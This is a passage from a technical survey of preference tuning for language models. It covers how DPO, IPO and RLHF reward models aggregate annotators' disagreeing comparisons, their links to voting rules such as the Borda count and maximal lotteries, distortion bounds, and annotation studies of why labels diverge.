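Suppose the judge picks the cautious answer over the encouraging one 60 times out of 100. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the tuned model's odds of giving the cautious answer are exp(0.405/β). With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the tuned model gives the cautious answer 60% of the time, matching the judge. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the cautious answer about 98% of the time.

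The objective can therefore preserve a range of answers, but at common settings of β it largely eliminates that range. Whitfill and Slocum trained with β = 0.1, adapting a recipe that used 0.01. At β = 0.02, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the odds in this example would be over 600 million to one. Real training stops well before reaching the ideal model, so actual shares should be less extreme. A later section covers measurements of how varied trained models' answers are.

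The reference model matters as well. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the objective reproduces the judge's proportions only if β is 1 and the reference model favours no answer. The table gives the cautious answer's share after tuning, still with a judge who picks it 60% of the time:

| β | Reference share 20% | Reference share 50% | Reference share 80% |
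|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 98% | almost 100% |

A large β keeps the tuned model's answers varied but also preserves the reference model's tendencies. If the reference model rarely gave the cautious answer, the tuned model will still give it only 27% of the time at β = 1. Lowering β removes those tendencies, but the tuned model then gives a mildly preferred answer almost every time.

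Xiao and colleagues found that reference models often have extreme preferences between two particular texts, perhaps because longer texts are far less probable. The models' preferences about framing may be less extreme, because a cautious answer can be worded in thousands of ways, and if all of them earn the same reward, the calculation applies to their combined probability.

### What happens with one label per pair

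The discussion so far assumed that the developer knew the 60% preference rate. A developer who collects one label sees only whether the cautious answer won or lost, so the observed rate is 100% or 0%. Bradley-Terry can fit a rate of 100% only with an infinite reward gap. Azar and colleagues show that the ideal tuned model then never gives the rejected answer, no matter how large β, the weight on the divergence penalty, is.

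A few more labels may not help much. If the true preference rate is 80%, three labels will all favour the same answer about half the time. If a judge prefers the cautious answer 60% of the time, a single label will favour the encouraging answer 40% of the time, and a model that fit that label perfectly would never give the answer the judge usually prefers.

Training on language is less extreme, since one network has to fit all the pairs. If the judge labels 100 similar job questions once each and chooses the cautious answer in 60, the network may learn something close to a 60% preference. But a large network can also memorise each pair. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF has some protection against this because developers deliberately keep the reward model from fitting the labels perfectly, so the differences between its scores stay finite. DPO lacks that protection, although stopping training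 early helps.

One demonstration of the problem used three abstract answers and compared each pair once. The first answer beat both others, and the second beat the third. DPO moved all the probability to the first answer at every penalty strength tested.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with an answer's chance of beating a randomly drawn answer. Because that chance lies between 0 and 1, the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps its effect. For example, if two answers are drawn equally often and one always wins, the winner has a 75% chance of beating a random draw, because half the time it is compared with itself and counted as even. The other answer has a 25% chance. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, IPO's ideal model gives the winner 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. If the judge prefers one answer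 only 60% of the time, that answer's share at β = 0.1 is about 73%, compared with 98% under the usual objective.

In Azar and colleagues' toy test, IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong, but they did not try it on language models. IPO also does not recover how strong each preference was because, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes, it aims for the same gap on every pair. A slight preference about tone therefore gets the same target as a preference against a dangerous error. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability drifts from the reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the result also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare, since "a randomly drawn answer" means one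 drawn from that selection.

### Training a model to match the judge's proportions

Xiao and colleagues looked for a tuning penalty that would make the best model's probabilities match those implied by the reward model. They found that it must essentially be log p(y), the logarithm of the tuned model's own probability for the answer. With this penalty, the objective is the average reward plus the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The derivation above, with β = 1 and the reference model removed, shows that the best model then has probabilities proportional to exp(r). For the 60/40 judge, these are 60% and 40%, whatever probabilities the reference model assigned.

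The plain version worked badly. A 1.3-billion-parameter model produced unnatural text with a perplexity of over 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. (Perplexity measures how improbable the words are, and lower is usually better.) The researchers suspect that removing the reference model removed the main protection against nonsense, which makes up nearly all possible strings of words and on which the reward model is unreliable. They restored the usual penalty for texts to which the reference model assigns low probability and used the new penalty only for the rest.

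This conditional version reduced the mismatch between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's by 41% on the small model and 29% on the larger Llama-2-7B. On Llama-2-7B, however, the answers became more than twice as long and their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to encourage variety. The test compared the tuned model's preferences with the reward model's, not with people's. If single labels have led the reward model to exaggerate a 60% preference, the tuned model will exaggerate it too.

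Matching can also be the wrong aim. If the judge picks a false answer 10% of the time, a matched model will give false answers 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. Someone would have to identify those prompts in advance, since the labels look the same for both kinds of prompt.

### When the pairs cannot locate the best level of caution

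A single score can express a preference for moderation, because a reward model can give its highest score to an answer in the middle. The difficulty is that the comparison pairs may not contain enough information for the model to learn to do this.

Suppose there are three answers to the job question, with low, moderate and high caution, and that the judge likes the moderate one best. The developer happens to collect only comparisons between low and moderate caution, and the judge picks moderate 73% of the time. That fixes the gap between those two scores at 1 point but leaves the third score free. Here are two of the many reward functions that fit, with the share of each answer after tuning from an even reference model at β = 1:

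| Caution | Score if moderate is best | Share | Score if more is better | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 21% | 0 | 9% |
| Moderate | 1 | 58% | 1 | 24% |
| High | 0 | 21% | 2 | 67% |

Both reward functions predict every recorded choice equally well, so the training loss is the same. But their highest-scoring answers differ, and at β = 0.1 a model trained on either function would give that function's top answer more than 99.9% of the time. A million more comparisons between low and moderate caution would not distinguish the two functions. Which one training finds depends on the network and on what it has learned from other prompts. If the network has learned something like an "amount of caution" feature, the simplest way to fit the pairs may be to reward more of it.

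Methods that skip the reward model can also leave the probabilities of uncompared answers undetermined. Azar and colleagues show this for IPO with an example of three possible answers and comparisons between only two of them. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared answers, but the third answer's probability could be anything. The same applies to DPO, whose loss also depends only on the two answers in each pair.

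Comparing moderate with high caution would determine the high-caution answer's score. If the judge again picks moderate 73% of the time, that score must be 0. Under Bradley-Terry, comparing low with high caution would also work, because a comparison with either of the other answers is enough to fix the third answer's score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows more generally that efficient learning depends on how the comparisons connect the answers as well as on how clear the preferences are.

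Developers can miss the necessary pairs because the answers they compare often come from the model they are about to tune. If that model rarely writes very cautious answers, few will appear in the data. Tuning then makes the model more cautious, and it may begin to write answers unlike any that the judge compared. Raheja and Pochhi describe one remedy, which is to alternate between tuning the model and collecting new comparisons of its current answers. A model that had become too cautious would then produce very cautious answers for the judge to reject. The new comparisons would still locate the peak only for the prompts the developer used, and the right amount of caution for someone with six months of savings may be too much for someone with five years' worth. Experiments on new prompts can test whether a model learns to adjust its caution to such differences.

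## Theory: combining the comparisons of people who disagree

When many people label the pairs, the reward model usually has no record of who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a label but is missing from the training data, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or facts they assumed about the user. Training still produces a single score for each answer, so it has to combine conflicting choices by some rule, even if the developer never picked one.

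### Why the scores follow the Borda count

That rule is close to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that scores each option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

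Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Write p(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer z, and r(y) for the score of y. Raising r(y) slightly changes the average loss in proportion to a difference: how often the model predicts that y will win, minus how often y actually wins. At the best fit this difference is zero, so for every answer y

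average over z of p(y, z) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

where z is a randomly drawn answer, and an answer drawn against itself counts as half a win. The left side is the Borda score of y, expressed as a proportion. The right side increases with r(y), in the same way for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

DPO offers no escape, since *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that it also follows the Borda count.

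Often this does no harm. Suppose each answer has a utility for each person, a number that measures how good the answer is for that person. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order matches the order of average utility if people's utilities vary around the average with the same distribution for every answer, and independently between answers.

The match can fail when a few people care much more than the rest. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information is a minor nuisance to them, but it may determine whether the poorer minority can afford college. Including it gives higher average utility, but answers that include it lose most comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

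Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions to workers. A reward model trained on both Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and its harmlessness pairs isn't told which standard the workers applied to each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness pairs preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness pairs did so 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time. Almost any way of averaging the two sets would give a rate between those of the single-standard models, so this is weak evidence for the Borda count in particular. It does show that mixing two standards can produce a level of caution that neither group of workers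 asked for.

### Five people and the job question

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the problem with five people ranking three colours. The same votes work for the job question. Two people rank the answers balanced, cautious, encouraging, and three rank them encouraging, balanced, cautious. If everyone compares every pair, the wins are:

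| Answer | Against balanced | Against encouraging | Against cautious | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Encouraging | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Cautious | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives scores of about 1.55 for the balanced answer, 1.24 for the encouraging one and 0 for the cautious one. The balanced answer scores highest even though three of the five people put the encouraging one first. No three scores can fit all three pairs, and the closest fit puts the top two answers in the wrong order, predicting that balanced beats encouraging 58% of the time when the true figure is 40%. If the reference model gives each answer equally often and β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model would give the balanced answer about 95% of the time.

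Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a defect. A majority ranks the encouraging answer first, so it beats each of the others head to head, which in voting theory makes it a Condorcet winner. They think an alignment method should return a Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count more sympathetically, as favouring answers that many people find tolerable over answers that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. Here, two people rank the encouraging answer last, and nobody ranks the balanced answer last. Critics usually complain that such compromises reward blandness, which could be a serious drawback in an adviser.

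The compromise reading is reasonable for these votes but doesn't hold in general. Suppose the two cautious-minded people had ranked the answers cautious, balanced, encouraging. The balanced answer would then be everyone's second choice but would get 5 wins to the encouraging answer's 6. It won the original vote only because all five people preferred it to the cautious answer. Whether it should have won depends on how much the other three people would lose by getting their second choice, which their labels don't record.

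A small change in how the developer prepares the data can reverse the outcome. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training. The fitted scores then rank answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. The encouraging answer wins two contests and the balanced answer wins one, so the same five people's comparisons would produce an encouraging assistant.

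The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three people who favour encouragement falsely said they preferred the cautious answer to the balanced one, the balanced answer would fall to 5 wins and their favourite would come first with 6. Paid annotators who never use the assistant have little to gain from misreporting, but users whose feedback trains the assistant they rely on have more to gain.

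### How the set of answers changes the winner

If the developer had never included the cautious answer, the encouraging one would have beaten the balanced one by three votes to two. Adding an answer that almost nobody wants therefore reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody has changed their mind. The outcome also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. For these five people, the balanced answer comes first only if cautious answers make up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. That share usually depends on what the model happened to write, so the model's tendencies before tuning can decide which kind of answer wins.

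Near-duplicate answers, which language models easily produce, cause a related problem. Suppose the model writes four versions of the balanced answer that differ only in wording, and annotators split evenly between them. Each version now wins 58% of its comparisons, so the balanced answer loses first place to the encouraging answer, which wins 60%.

Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to clones, and a repair that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. To use the repair, a developer has to decide how to measure the similarity of two answers. This is awkward for risk framing because the cautious and encouraging answers contain the same facts. A measure based mainly on content might treat them as clones and discount the difference that the annotators were judging.

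A real reward model uses one network to score every answer, so it can't choose each score freely. For a simplified reward model that adds up fixed features of an answer, Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that training can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because ranking that pair wrongly may let the model fit many other pairs better. The proof shows that such mistakes are possible but not how often large networks make them. Still, the result means a real reward model may lack even the Borda count's better properties.

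### What an even split can mean

Suppose half the labels favour the cautious answer and half the encouraging one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would produce this split. In the first, every annotator is equally likely to choose either answer. In the second, half the annotators always prefer caution and half always prefer encouragement. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the interface requires a choice. If each annotator labels the pair only once, the data from all three populations look the same, however many annotators there are.

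The right response differs in each case. A developer can average out the coin-flippers' noise, but would do better to give the firm opposites different answers. If nobody has a preference, asking the user for more information might help. Saravanan and colleagues prove that two changes to the labelling task can tell the populations apart:

| Population | Same person asked twice | Given the option to abstain |
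|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | Contradicts themselves half the time | Still chooses |
| Firm opposites | Gives the same label again | Still chooses |
| No preference | Contradicts themselves half the time | Abstains |

Asking people to compare the same pair twice separates noise from firm disagreement. If two annotators disagree with each other more often than one annotator disagrees with their own earlier label, the gap comes from firm differences between people. Repeated labels don't distinguish annotators who choose at random from those who have no preference, so the abstain option is also needed.

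The proof assumes that the second label is independent of the first, given the person's underlying view. People who remember their first choice may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make random choices look like firm preferences. The method also needs a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated annotators, with 512 ordinary labels for each pair as well as the repeats and abstentions. No developer could collect this many labels for every prompt, so developers would have to pool similar prompts and assume that people disagree about them for similar reasons.

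A related line of work tries to recover the different types of annotator, such as the share who generally favour caution. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and co-workers with showing that pairwise labels may be insufficient when types are hidden, and that richer feedback, such as comparisons of three answers, may be needed. Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator has their own reward function, a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. One comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposites, but two are enough to recover the whole mix of types under what Halpern and colleagues call mild structural conditions. They also cite a result that asking annotators to pick the best of three answers reveals essentially everything about their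 utilities, again under structural conditions.

Raheja and Pochhi go further, stating that rankings of three or more answers are necessary, which seems too strong as a general rule given the result for two comparisons. Both kinds of feedback work because they link several judgements to the same person. Suppose annotators each label the job question and a question about a risky investment, and half the labels on each favour caution. If the people who choose caution on one nearly always choose it on the other, there are probably two types of annotator. If the two choices are unrelated, there may be no types. A dataset that drops annotators' identities can't support this inference, even if each person labelled hundreds of pairs.

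### How far training can fall short

Hidden disagreement would matter less if the resulting model still served people well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the tuned model

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and 2 means people get half the average utility they could have had. For each training method, Gölz and colleagues look for the population that makes the ratio largest. They consider one prompt with a finite set of answers, and each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1. Each user chooses by their own Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap in utility, multiplied by a number s, replaces the gap in scores. A larger s means people more reliably pick the answer they value more. (The paper calls this number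 β, renamed here to avoid confusion with the weight on the divergence penalty.) With s = 1, a user picks an answer of utility 1 over an answer of utility 0 73% of the time, and with s = 5, 99.3% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Suppose s = 5 and one of many answers to the job question warns that quitting could cost someone their work visa. For 20% of users, this warning has a utility of 1 and every other answer has a utility of 0. For the remaining 80%, the warning has a utility of 0 and every other answer has a utility of about 0.1. The minority almost always choose the warning, while the majority choose against it only slightly more often than not, so every pair of answers splits 50/50. Yet the warning has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other answer. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can identify the warning as the best answer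 except by luck.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user and enough possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is about 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.53 for s = 5, and it approaches s/2 as s grows. The guarantee gets worse as choices become more reliable, because they carry less information about how strongly people feel.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

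One method that reaches this limit, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the single reward score with a game between two models. Each model answers the prompt, and its payoff is the share of people who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the other's. Developers train the models toward an equilibrium, where neither can improve its payoff by changing how often it gives each answer. They can approximate this by having a model compete against versions of itself.

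Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the equilibrium is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the answers such that no other set would be preferred to it on average. If one answer beats every other head to head, the lottery always selects it. Nash learning would therefore always give the five people above the encouraging answer, and the two who ranked it last would have no influence on the result.

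The maximal lottery mixes answers when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 55% of people prefer the cautious answer to the balanced one, 60% prefer balanced to encouraging, and 65% prefer encouraging to cautious. This can happen even if each person ranks the answers consistently. The maximal lottery then gives the cautious answer one third of the time, the balanced answer half the time and the encouraging answer one sixth of the time. Each of the three answers wins against this mixture as often as it loses.

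Maura-Rivero and colleagues think such a mixture properly reflects a lack of agreement. A reward model would instead break the circle, perhaps because of small accidents in training, and then mostly give one answer. The mixture is fairer to the population, but it has the same drawback for an individual user as distributional pluralism. Someone who needs caution is no more likely to receive it than someone who needs encouragement, and a user who asks again may get different advice.

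The lottery's probabilities also don't match the share of people who favour each answer. If there are only two answers and people split 60/40, the lottery always gives the majority's answer, whereas the matching that Xiao and colleagues aimed for would give the minority's answer 40% of the time. Duplicates affect the lottery less than the Borda count, because adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change the total probability that the answer and its copies receive. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the result.

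Gölz and colleagues compare the methods in the limit of unlimited comparisons:

| Method | No limit on leaving the reference model | KL divergence from the reference model limited |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least (1 − o(1))s, at most O(s²) | At least e^Ω(s), or unbounded |
| Nash learning | (1/2 + o(1))s | (1/2 + o(1))s |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least (1/2 + o(1))s | At least (1/2 + o(1))s |

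As s grows, o(1) shrinks to zero, O(s²) grows no faster than a multiple of s², and e^Ω(s) grows at least exponentially. The exact upper limit for RLHF without a divergence limit is the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 for s = 5. The "unbounded" entry applies when the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently. With a divergence limit, the comparison is with the best model that stays within the same limit.

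The exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model can give. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference model almost never produces. The scores of two other answers then depend mostly on how often each beats the popular answer, not on how they compare with each other. A tiny minority with strong views can push the worse of the two slightly ahead. The limit keeps the tuned model from giving the popular answer, so the model gives the worse of the other two.

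This case is rather contrived, since developers often compare answers from the model they are about to tune, which makes such a mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two sources match exactly, beyond the lower limit of (1 − o(1))s. Their results are a good argument for Nash learning as protection against the worst case, but they don't show that it serves typical users better. The results also depend on comparing utilities between people, which is hard for something like a preference for encouragement.

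### Guarantees for groups

The average can also be good while some people get poor results. Suppose half of all users get a utility of 1 from the cautious answer and 0 from the encouraging one, and the other half get the reverse. Any fixed mixture of the two answers gives an average of 0.5. An assistant with information about which half each user belonged to could achieve an average of 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to use information about which groups a user belongs to. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap, so one user can belong to both "parents" and "people over 50". Solving a separate problem for each group would give that user two conflicting mixtures of answers. The paper's algorithm keeps a mixture for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixtures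 for all their groups. After each comparison, it updates the mixtures and weights of that user's groups.

With one comparison per user and enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best fixed mixture for that group. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest group shrinks. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the divergence limit allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst-case guarantee is no better than the one for the whole population.

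Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups, including an age group, people with children, and everyone together. They turned the ratings into simulated comparisons, trained on one comparison per person, and measured the results on other people's ratings. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning, which learns one mixture for everybody, served the worst-off group less well than random choice. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. The theory offers no guarantee in that setting, so these results show that actual losses can be far smaller than the worst case.

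In a second test, closer to questions of tone, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people with different ages, educations and preferred writing styles. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 with the new method and 1.36 with ordinary Nash learning. Real readers might differ less neatly than these simulated ones.

The researchers call both tests exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data. The method also requires data on which groups each user belongs to, in training and when the assistant answers. For the job question, the most useful groupings would separate people who can afford to lose their savings from those who can't, or people who tend to act quickly from those who tend to hesitate, and an assistant often can't tell which kind of person it is talking to.

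## Annotation studies: why people choose differently

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement among annotators as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal if it comes from their own beliefs and experience. Researchers study annotators' labels to estimate how much of each there is.

### How often annotators disagree

Public datasets often contain only the combined result of several people's labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual labels behind two of them. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs, either calling a tie or choosing one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people separately scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated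 the answer each person scored higher as the one that person preferred.

They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about the better answer, leaving out pairs with nothing but ties and slight preferences.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contested pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

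Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Experts can disagree just as much. In *EMPATH* (2026), two licensed psychologists agreed on only 8 of 17 comparisons (47%) of emotional-support conversations.

Carelessness alone could produce disagreement rates close to these, so the rates do not show that people want different things. Suppose all annotators share the same view of every pair, but each picks the wrong answer 10% of the time. Four annotators would then disagree on about 34% of pairs, and three would disagree on 27%. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for pairs with significant preferences in both directions, although an annotator who mixed up the two answers could create such a pair.

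### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What differs or is missing | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
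| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecification | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refuse against refuse | Two ways of declining or challenging a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
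| Complexity | Level of expertise assumed | 10% | 10% |
| Comply against refuse | One answer helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model claims it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. They report that more than 75% of disagreements involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

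The list has no category for risk framing in ordinary advice, but some pairs come close. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says none are acceptable, and the other lists methods. Another prompt asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer gently says that all people can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologises and flatly corrects the premise. Neither accepts the premise, so the annotators were largely choosing between two tones. Such pairs probably appear only in MultiPref because it includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

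The percentages are rough because they come from only 50 pairs per dataset. A figure of 20% means ten pairs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on which causes applied (kappa was just under 0.6 on both datasets).

A bigger weakness is that they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Almost any two answers differ in length, so a difference in length may have had nothing to do with the disagreement. Testing this would require checking how often the same differences appear in pairs that annotators agreed on. Researchers' guesses about causes can also be wrong. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and gave reasons for their labels. Those reasons only weakly matched the categories that linguists had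 assigned, with an agreement score of 0.30 out of 1.

### Reward models on contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when annotators agree on which is better and close together when they don't. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They report that the gap between scores was about as wide on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label rather than only the majority label.

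"About as decisive" is too strong for at least one of these models, which was trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores. Its average gap on contested pairs was 1.22 points, about halfway between the 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and the 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. On pairs with significant preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34.

Even so, the gap did not help identify contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a randomly drawn contested pair is ranked as more contested than a randomly drawn agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. All the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A narrow gap is also ambiguous, since it could equally mean that everyone thinks the answers are tied.

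Their alternative gives each answer two numbers, a mean for how good people find it on average and a variance for how much their opinions differ. The model treats the answer's reward as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. If the draws for two answers are within half a point of each other, the model predicts a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 points predicts a slight preference, and a larger difference predicts a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted mix of labels resembles the annotators' actual mix.

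| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted spread of 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Accuracy here is how often the model gave the higher score to the answer an annotator chose. The mean-and-variance model matched Bradley-Terry on accuracy and was clearly better at detection. It also beat an earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignored ties and preference strength and was only 53% accurate on MultiPref.

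A detection score of about 0.6 is still low. A method with that score might help a developer choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but it would mislabel many pairs if used alone. High variance also doesn't show why annotators disagree, because careless labels and a conflict of values can both produce it.

### LLM judges on contested pairs

LLM judges often pick a winner even when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues used the judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it did so in 57.3% of contested pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones.

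The judge's choices also followed a pattern. When people disagreed about a pair in which one answer complied and the other refused, the judge favoured the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers were refusals, it depended on how they refused:

| Feature of the refusal | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Prescribes a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
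| Criticises the user's request or values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| States clearly that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

A developer who used this judge to label training pairs would apply one taste in refusals to every user, on pairs where people's tastes differ. But a contested pair may still have a three-to-one majority, so without the human votes on these pairs, one can't tell how often the judge agreed with most people.

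The judge also scored replies to underspecified prompts, giving an average of 8.48 out of 10 to those that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. This could matter for the job question, where the best reply may be to ask about other income before giving advice.

The same problem affects benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used their score-spread model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's LLM judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, one model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other model's answer in five. They recommend leaving such prompts out of general benchmarks. This would stop a benchmark from penalising a model for a reasonable policy on refusals, but developers would need another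 way to check how models handle these prompts.

### Prompts with several correct answers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether reward models do worse when a prompt has several correct answers. They took 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each one. They then compared the average estimate with the predictions of a popular open reward model.

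The correlation was 0.802 on the 44 prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 on the 106 with several. A correlation can fall simply because the estimates vary less, but the errors were also larger on prompts with several correct answers. The predicted share of people was off by an average of 26 percentage points on these prompts, compared with 16 on those with one correct answer. The reward model did worst on prompts that had several correct answers and came from two datasets it had not trained on, where the correlation was only 0.25.

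Padmakumar and colleagues also state in their abstract that reward models do poorly when the two answers are paraphrases of each other. Their results don't support this. The correlation was 0.631 for the 26 pairs of paraphrases and 0.640 for the other pairs, and the average error was smaller for the paraphrases.

They tried to improve the reward model by adding a margin m to its training loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen) + m))

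They set the margin m for each pair by sampling ten judgements from a language model, Llama-3 70B Instruct. The margin is 1 if all ten agree, 0.6 if they split eight to two, and 0 if they split evenly. A larger margin trains the reward model to score the chosen answer further above the rejected one. This raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several correct answers, but made almost no difference on the others.

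The main finding supports the argument that preference tuning handles open prompts badly, but three people's guesses about ten others don't measure what a population prefers. Ten samples from one language model are an even weaker substitute for ten people.

### When a label may not express a preference

Both studies treat disagreement as evidence of differing preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether many labels express preferences at all. They draw on decades of research into surveys and decisions to describe three ways a label can mislead.

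An annotator may have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated weakly with the answers they had given months earlier. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. An annotator who has never thought about how an adviser should present risk might still click on one of the answers to the job question.

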